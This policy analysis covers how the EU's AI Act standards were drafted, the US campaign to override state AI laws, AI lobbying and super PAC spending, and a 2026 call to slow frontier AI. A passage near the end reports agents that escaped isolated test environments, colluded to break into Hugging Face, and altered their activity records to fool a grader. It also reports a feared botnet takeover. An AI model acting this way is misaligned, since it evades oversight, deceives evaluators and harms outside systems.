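No official list of JTC 21's members exists, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others who were described as members in colleagues' posts or online biographies. It found 143 people.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
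| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The investigators combined the first two groups and concluded that corporate interests held 55% of the seats they could identify. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The sample is missing at least 57 people, since the Commission told the investigators that more than 200 experts took part. If there were exactly 200, the share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing people were. The investigators saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants can win clients by advertising their membership, while civil servants gain much less from it.

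In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group led by ETUC sent out its own questionnaire. According to the Commission, civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no percentages, and the results are on the committee's closed platform. In January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

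Both counts could be right if they classify consultants differently. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, and participants at JTC 21 meetings hear only each other's names and countries. A consultant might work for a large AI company, a small one or a public body, and might reasonably describe herself as independent on a questionnaire. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were not counted as industry, industry would hold 38% of the identified seats. Anonymous sources told the investigators that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office, but the sources gave no names.

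The national committees, which control the votes, have fewer outsiders. In France more than half of the members come from industry and 4% from civil society. Only two of the 89 British members represent civil society. In the Netherlands 30 of 52 members come from industry. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21. They must present the position their committee agreed on, but they can influence the discussion by choosing which parts to emphasize.

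An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people follow the subject in practice and at most five write the standards, so headcounts do not measure who does the work. Having so few writers can also work in an outsider's favor. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that drafted the quality management standard, and ANEC says its experts contributed to that text from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

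The main barriers for civil society and small firms are time and experience. One non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to documents, and ETUC's representative called the work a full-time job. Much of the early drafting also happens in the international bodies ISO and IEC, where the four EU-funded organizations have no automatic right to attend. Lund University researchers White and Larsson (2025) add in *Standards development for the EU AI Act* that universities take part much less than they should.

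Efforts to speed up the work may have raised these barriers. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the delayed drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The board also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote if a draft passed its enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then leave any comments for the next version, so companies could rely on a text with known, uncorrected faults. JTC 21 does not seem to have skipped the vote on the quality management standard, since iTeh's catalogue records one.

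### What the quality management standard requires

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286* (October 2025) defines "quality" as compliance with the Act, whereas an ordinary quality standard also covers customers' expectations. The final text may differ in places.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the draft it must:

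- define the software's purpose and turn the law's requirements into features that it can test;
- set limits for acceptable test results and test the software before selling it;
- check suppliers of data, models and components;
- give named roles responsibility for risk management and legal compliance;
- monitor the software for as long as customers use it;
- report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and 15 days otherwise.

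The draft makes the company set its own limits. If the software recommends men more often than women, for example, the draft does not specify whether a gap of two or ten percentage points is acceptable. Separate standards on risk and bias may narrow that choice. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that standards tend to regulate processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, warned that a company could complete every step and still cause harm.

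The draft is weakest on the people a system affects. One example describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" for software that manages or recruits staff, but under the operative sentence a provider only "should consider" consultation, so a company that consults nobody can still comply. The draft also contains no requirement on job displacement.

An annex lists the parts of the Act for which the standard gives a presumption of conformity. For risk management, the presumption holds only if the company's risk management system itself complies with the Act. The standard that would establish that compliance, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached public enquiry only in May 2026. The presumption does not cover Article 17(2), which lets companies scale the quality management system to their size. The draft's introduction says smaller providers may do so, but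 a small company that simplifies its procedures would have to defend its choices without the presumption.

### The attempt to reuse ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for managing AI within an organization. An expert who worked on both the JTC 21 and ISO/IEC committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for Article 17.

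The source is anonymous, but the interest is plausible. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would have little to change and could use one system worldwide. Hallensleben also said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. A Microsoft employee who edited ISO/IEC 42001 later became JTC 21's editor for the same subject.

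There were also public-interest reasons to reuse international standards. Agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international work where it meets European needs, and a common standard would spare small exporters from running two systems. However, the international and European texts serve different purposes.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An organization and its processes | The AI systems a company provides and the processes behind them |
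| Meaning of risk | Risk to the organization | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Choice of measures | The company selects from a list of controls | Fixed requirements, though the company chooses technical methods |
| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity once cited |

How a standard defines risk could change a company's decision. Suppose fixing an unfair hiring tool would cost €2 million and the company expects to lose €500,000 in lawsuits if it does nothing. If only the risk to the company counts, it can reasonably leave the tool alone. Under the European definition, it must count the harm to rejected applicants, whether or not they sue.

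The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, mainly because of this difference, and the committee agreed to review the text line by line and keep only what fitted the Act. The companies that wanted to reuse the standard therefore failed to preserve its substance, but the draft retains some of its wording. It marks several clauses as modified versions of ISO/IEC 42001 and includes a table that matches the two texts for companies that already use the older one.

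### Late standards and the postponed law

In April 2025 the standards bodies warned of delays, saying that editing, assessment and votes would take much of that year and, for some texts, part of 2026 (Euronews, 2025). CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that in November the Commission pressed JTC 21 to deliver the "long-overdue" standards. After the first standard appeared, Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, listed 18 JTC 21 texts as published and 35 as still in development.

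In 2025 the European Commission argued for changing the law because missing standards, missing guidance and slow appointment of national authorities would raise companies' costs. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation the EU adopted on July 8, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which had been due in August 2026. The first duties now apply from December 2, 2027, and the rest from August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier burden than expected to delays in standards and in appointing national authorities.

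Companies openly sought to postpone the law. The European firms that asked for a two-year pause got a 16-month delay to the first of the high-risk duties. It is much less clear that anyone slowed down the standards to get this result. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected the largest technology companies of doing so, because those companies prefer to work through ISO. According to the same investigation, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did delay the work by more than a year, which fits the 17 months the project took to win approval.

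Other evidence suggests that the delay had ordinary causes. The Commission sent its first request before legislators had finished the Act, and no harmonised standard had dealt with fundamental rights before. The risk management standard reached the enquiry stage seven months after the quality management standard, so the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 cannot explain the whole delay. Member states were also late in appointing national authorities, which is not the job of standards committees. Companies selling in Europe also had reason to want clear standards soon.

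Some opposition to working faster was about fairness. Several JTC 21 members warned that the October 2025 shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Requiring broad agreement takes time and lets any large participant slow the work without admitting it. The available evidence is not enough to distinguish deliberate obstruction from honest disagreement, so this part of the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

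The EU could have applied the duties on time even though the standards were late. According to the draft quality standard, the Act's requirements are written to allow assessment without harmonised standards. Companies could have complied by justifying their own methods, at greater cost and with less certainty. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. The postponement was therefore a political choice to spare companies the extra cost of complying without standards, and it makes people judged by high-risk systems wait longer for protection.

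If the risk management standard takes as long from enquiry to citation as the quality management standard did, it will take effect around spring 2027, well before the new deadline.

### Who should write the standards

The Commission defends industry's large role in writing the standards. It told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialized knowledge, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules of its own expert groups to JTC 21, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a strong argument against exclusion, but it gives little reason to withhold the names of experts' employers, since publishing them would not stop anyone from taking part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

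Industry's knowledge also does not cover every question in a standard. An engineer knows how to measure the error rate of a hiring tool, but has no special authority to decide how many qualified applicants it may wrongly reject. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes some commentators' view that standards bodies must either settle such questions themselves, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek a consensus that may be impossible while the science of detecting bias is unsettled. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepted that leaving technical details to standards keeps the law from becoming even more complex, but objected to letting private organizations make decisions about fundamental rights.

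EU court rulings have strengthened the legal objection. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The second ruling undermines the sale of these standards.

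The Commission interprets the rulings narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and lists of participants remain confidential. By that reasoning, the public has had a right to read EN 18286 since October 2026, but has no right to know who argued for which clause during drafting. The Commission also says that it can reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content.

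Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September. In April 2026 she noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked to meet Commission officials before June 16 to discuss whether existing law lets the Commission demand more openness from the standards bodies.

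## Federal override of state AI laws

While the EU postponed its own rules, opponents of state AI laws in the United States asked the federal government to override them. Congress could preempt the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single act, but it had passed no such act by December 2026. AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on both sides of the dispute.

### From the budget bill to the courts

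The 2025 federal budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In December, President Trump tried another route, Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the money left over in a federal broadband program after network construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes later moves, including a March 2026 framework in which the White House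 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The administration also pressured Republican states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, had proposed a bill similar to California's SB 53 that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that the bill was "unfixable". It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

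xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that leads to unfair decisions about people. Legislators replaced the law before any court ruled. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder version based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The plaintiffs largely got what they wanted, although legislators may have had their own reasons for the change.

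The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, then proposed a policy statement on July 1, arguing that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed the law named in the proposal by then. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

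In August the Justice Department backed another xAI lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The federal campaign against state AI laws thus extends well beyond frontier safety. In late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

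In October the attorney general merged the litigation task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body mainly coordinates enforcement against foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, though it can still coordinate lawsuits against states.

### The bills in Congress

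In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required the largest developers to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to get other state measures struck down in court.

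Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that Obernolte had not endorsed, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026).

| Proposal | What happens to state laws | Federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No state AI laws for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development frozen for three years | Audits of the largest developers twice a year |
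| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive and weaker ones give way | More incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones |

Trahan's revision changes the federal standard from a ceiling on state requirements to a floor. If federal law required an audit every two years, any other state could still copy Illinois and require one every year, which a ceiling would prevent. But someone would have to decide whether a state law that requires faster incident reports and no audits is "more protective" than the federal one.

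In the incoming Congress, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Trahan would need votes from at least four Republicans as well as Trump's signature.

### One rulebook or fifty

The main industry argument is that fifty sets of rules cost more than one. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that also found Europe's code too prescriptive. In a December 2026 debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He also said that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses could withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

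CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

The argument is weak for frontier developers. Only three states have passed safety laws for them, and those laws overlap heavily. Where they differ, a company can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's usual 15-day limit.

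Schruers's stronger examples involve other kinds of law, many of which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. It would preserve state rules that protect minors and state rules for companies that use AI systems but don't develop them. The bill would therefore relieve large developers, whose duties are fairly consistent across states, and do much less for the small businesses in his argument.

Opponents reply that preemption without a federal standard leaves no rule in place. If Congress had canceled the states' reporting deadlines in 2025, no developer would have had a legal duty to report a dangerous incident, though ordinary fraud and injury law would still have applied. A temporary freeze has a similar problem. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in the December debate. A freeze would also give companies less reason to support a federal standard.

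Fiefia does accept federal rules for catastrophic risks, because those cross state lines. This is the best argument for a national law, since Utah cannot protect itself from a dangerous model that a company trains elsewhere. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September for federal safety tests and incident reports without preemption of state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

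CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. A federal floor that states could exceed would give CCIA little of the uniformity it wants.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter. The figures below are in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures come from the campaign group Issue One, as quoted by Tech Oversight (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's third-quarter figure, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the other exact figures for that quarter.

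| Company | All of 2025 | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 13.1 or 16.6 | 4.1 | Usually above 3 per quarter |
| Nvidia | Almost 5, or 6 | 1.3 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | Just under 3 | 1.0 | 1.53 |

Alphabet's two figures for 2025 come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) and from Issue One, whose counts for the company are higher than those in most of the press. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

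*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, whereas the figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, which make the companies hard to compare but don't explain why two sums based on the same filings disagree. POGO may also have counted payments to outside lobbying firms.

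Of those three companies, Nvidia increased its spending fastest, by about 65% between the first and third quarters of 2026. Meta still spent slightly more in the third quarter than the three companies combined reported in their own filings. But Meta also lobbies about children's safety, privacy, taxes and trade, so its total is a poor measure of its lobbying on AI rules.

The filings list topics and bills but not which side a company took, so they don't show who wanted Congress to override state laws. In the third quarter Anthropic listed export controls, AI provisions in a child safety bill and a bill on data centers' electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, security tests of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Nvidia's topics included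 export controls and competition policy. Campaign money is better evidence of who wanted the override.

### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Public First launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

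Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

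The two AI networks followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake used its money to punish candidates who favored strict rules and to support friendly candidates in both parties. It spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, more than the two AI networks combined.

Leading the Future's network ran ads supporting candidates from both parties, with conflicting messages about MAGA, Trump's political movement. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad by the network's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another of the network's ads called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

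### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In June he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The result is the industry's best-known election success, but it is weak evidence that money beat Bores, because his supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents by almost two to one. The winner also ran on the same subject, so his victory doesn't seem to be a clear gain for Leading the Future. The attack may still have deterred other legislators from sponsoring bills like the RAISE Act by showing that they would face millions of dollars in hostile ads, but this effect is hard to measure.

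The spending also caused problems for the donors. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. He wrote in an internal message that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

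By then both networks were spending much less. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers thought the companies had realized how unpopular AI was. In a poll commissioned by a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate.

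### Reconciling the totals

News reports gave very different totals for the two networks.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on congressional primaries |
| $52.6 million | Both networks' spending in safe seats, by late September |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count |
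| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors |

The first two figures overlap because a seat that is safe for one party can still have a hard-fought primary. The $180 million, from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), is money given, not spent, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end.

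The remaining gap is harder to explain. The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million, or $38 million more than the count for House and Senate seats. Some of the difference went to other races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. The networks may also be counting staff, polling and general advertising that does not name a candidate.

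### Why the win rates mislead

According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates (85%) backed by Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, won, with two races still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates (59%) backed by its rival, Public First, won. This seems to suggest that Leading the Future spent its money better.

A win rate means little unless we know how many of the candidates would have won anyway. Suppose a group backs 36 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 12 who each have a 45% chance. Even if its money changed no votes, it could expect 40.7 wins on average, which is almost exactly Leading the Future's result. The split is hypothetical, but the network did spend most of its general election money on safe seats.

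The contested races went differently. Leading the Future's largest general election spending, between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. But Democrats did very well in that election, so those losses are no better evidence about the effect of AI money than the easy wins are. The win rates also leave out the Bores race, because Leading the Future opposed him and counted no candidate of its own there.

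Spending on safe seats can still buy influence because the primary is the real contest and the winner may stay in Congress for decades. According to Common Dreams, The New York Times concluded that the networks had also ingratiated themselves with people likely to hold power. But grateful politicians do not reliably take their donors' side. Donalds came out in favor of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose, and McAdams called for "federal guardrails". How these members vote on preemption will be a much better measure of the networks' influence.

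Two of Public First's wins are easier to interpret. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, will both enter the House. Their records on AI regulation make their votes easier to predict.

### Payments through Delaware

The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Its Republican arm, American Mission, paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and its Democratic arm, Think Big, paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the article. The payments covered advertising, production and consulting. The two networks' combined spending on Bores was also $21.3 million, but that is a different total.

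Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending, had filed a complaint about this with the Federal Election Commission in May, alleging that the two arms broke disclosure rules by hiding whom they really paid. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both companies registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centers as their addresses.

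The arrangement hides the super PACs' suppliers but not their donors. A lawyer at Campaign Legal Center suggested that the suppliers may not want the public to know they work for the network. Consultants who serve one party may also have trouble with clients if they help a group that supports both. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The commission has not ruled on the complaint because it lacks a quorum.

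The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, poses a more serious problem for voters because it can run ads on political issues without naming its donors. HR NEWS (2026) notes in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the side calling for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

### Do incumbents want one thing?

Political spending shows divisions within the AI industry over regulation, though critics often write as if it had a single position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of Anthropic paid for opposite campaigns, and their networks fought over the same seat in Manhattan. OpenAI is also divided internally. The company publicly supported Illinois's audit law, while Brockman funded a network that wants to override such laws, and OpenAI employees objected. Brockman gave his own money, so his gift does not establish the company's position.

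Differing interests explain part of this. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has warned that regulation burdens startups. Anthropic already does much of what the state laws require, so a strict rule would cost it less than it would cost large rivals that do not. It could therefore gain from regulation that burdens established competitors, even if small companies are exempt. This is a possible motive, but nothing in the filings or donations shows that it is the real one, and Amodei may simply believe what he says about the danger.

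The division makes entry-restricting capture less likely, because the largest firms would have to agree on a costly rule, or at least not spend tens of millions of dollars fighting it. It does less to prevent corrosive capture, because one camp can weaken a rule alone if it has access to the right officials. The override campaign achieved most where the White House led it, in Utah and perhaps Colorado. Public Citizen estimates that AI executives have given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and other projects linked to him. That is more than the two AI networks spent, though Trump might have opposed state AI laws without the money.

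The two networks also disagree on fewer issues than their ads suggest. Bloomberg describes both as promoters of AI, and neither lists limits on job displacement or data centers among its aims. They differ over how developers should prove that their systems are safe and whether the federal government or the states should require that proof.

A divided industry makes stalemate in Congress more likely, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But a stalemate leaves the state laws in force, which the group's donors had paid to prevent.

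## The call to slow frontier AI and the White House accord

Congress was still deadlocked over AI in September 2026 when the heads of several leading developers called for slower progress on frontier models. One of them asked governments to make the slowdown compulsory. President Trump refused to impose new rules. Instead, he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on September 29, under which each company checks its own systems and hires an outside auditor of its choice. By then critics had accused the companies of trying to form a cartel.

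### From a hacking incident to a White House lunch

The call followed a summer of accidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July OpenAI ran an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents communicated through a software repository shared by their supposedly isolated environments and together broke into the Hugging Face platform. They also altered records of their activity to fool the automated grader. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on August 26. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

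On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent at most four months at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because the industry was "gambling with our lives". His post drew 165 million views, according to the conservative columnist Erick Erickson in Townhall. A day later OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company had already published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

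On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear, which he did not present as a calculation, that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

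Altman agreed within a day and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably does not treat this as a full endorsement of the plan.

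Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models, disagreed. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, he said that a company unsure of its product's safety should not release it. That rule would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model.

Within three days of the essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, the article cites Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation that benefits them. Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold back China. Two weeks later, Trump invited the executives to a private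 lunch at the White House, where six of them signed the accord.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The argument depends on companies using the time for safety research, which a slowdown alone does not guarantee.

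He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" AI progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
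3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. For the third step, the essay sets out four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The proposals differ greatly in who pays for them and who controls them.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Whom it binds |
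|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic funds Accenture; METR was to use its own money | Anthropic chooses the evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise; OpenAI has made a similar one |
| Pace limits that companies agree on | Each company bears its own delay | The companies, with government support | Companies that join |
| Pace limits set by law | Each company bears its own delay | Legislators or a regulator | All US frontier developers |
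| Audits required by federal law | The developer, if Congress copies Illinois | Congress sets the duty | Developers that the law covers |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Six signatories, without legal force |

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison supports his case for access but not for independence, because bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot choose them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

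Limits on pace are harder to verify than safety practices. Amodei's model is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could partly solve this because they would see the training from inside, but they would not help with a foreign developer that refused to admit them.

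### The antitrust problem

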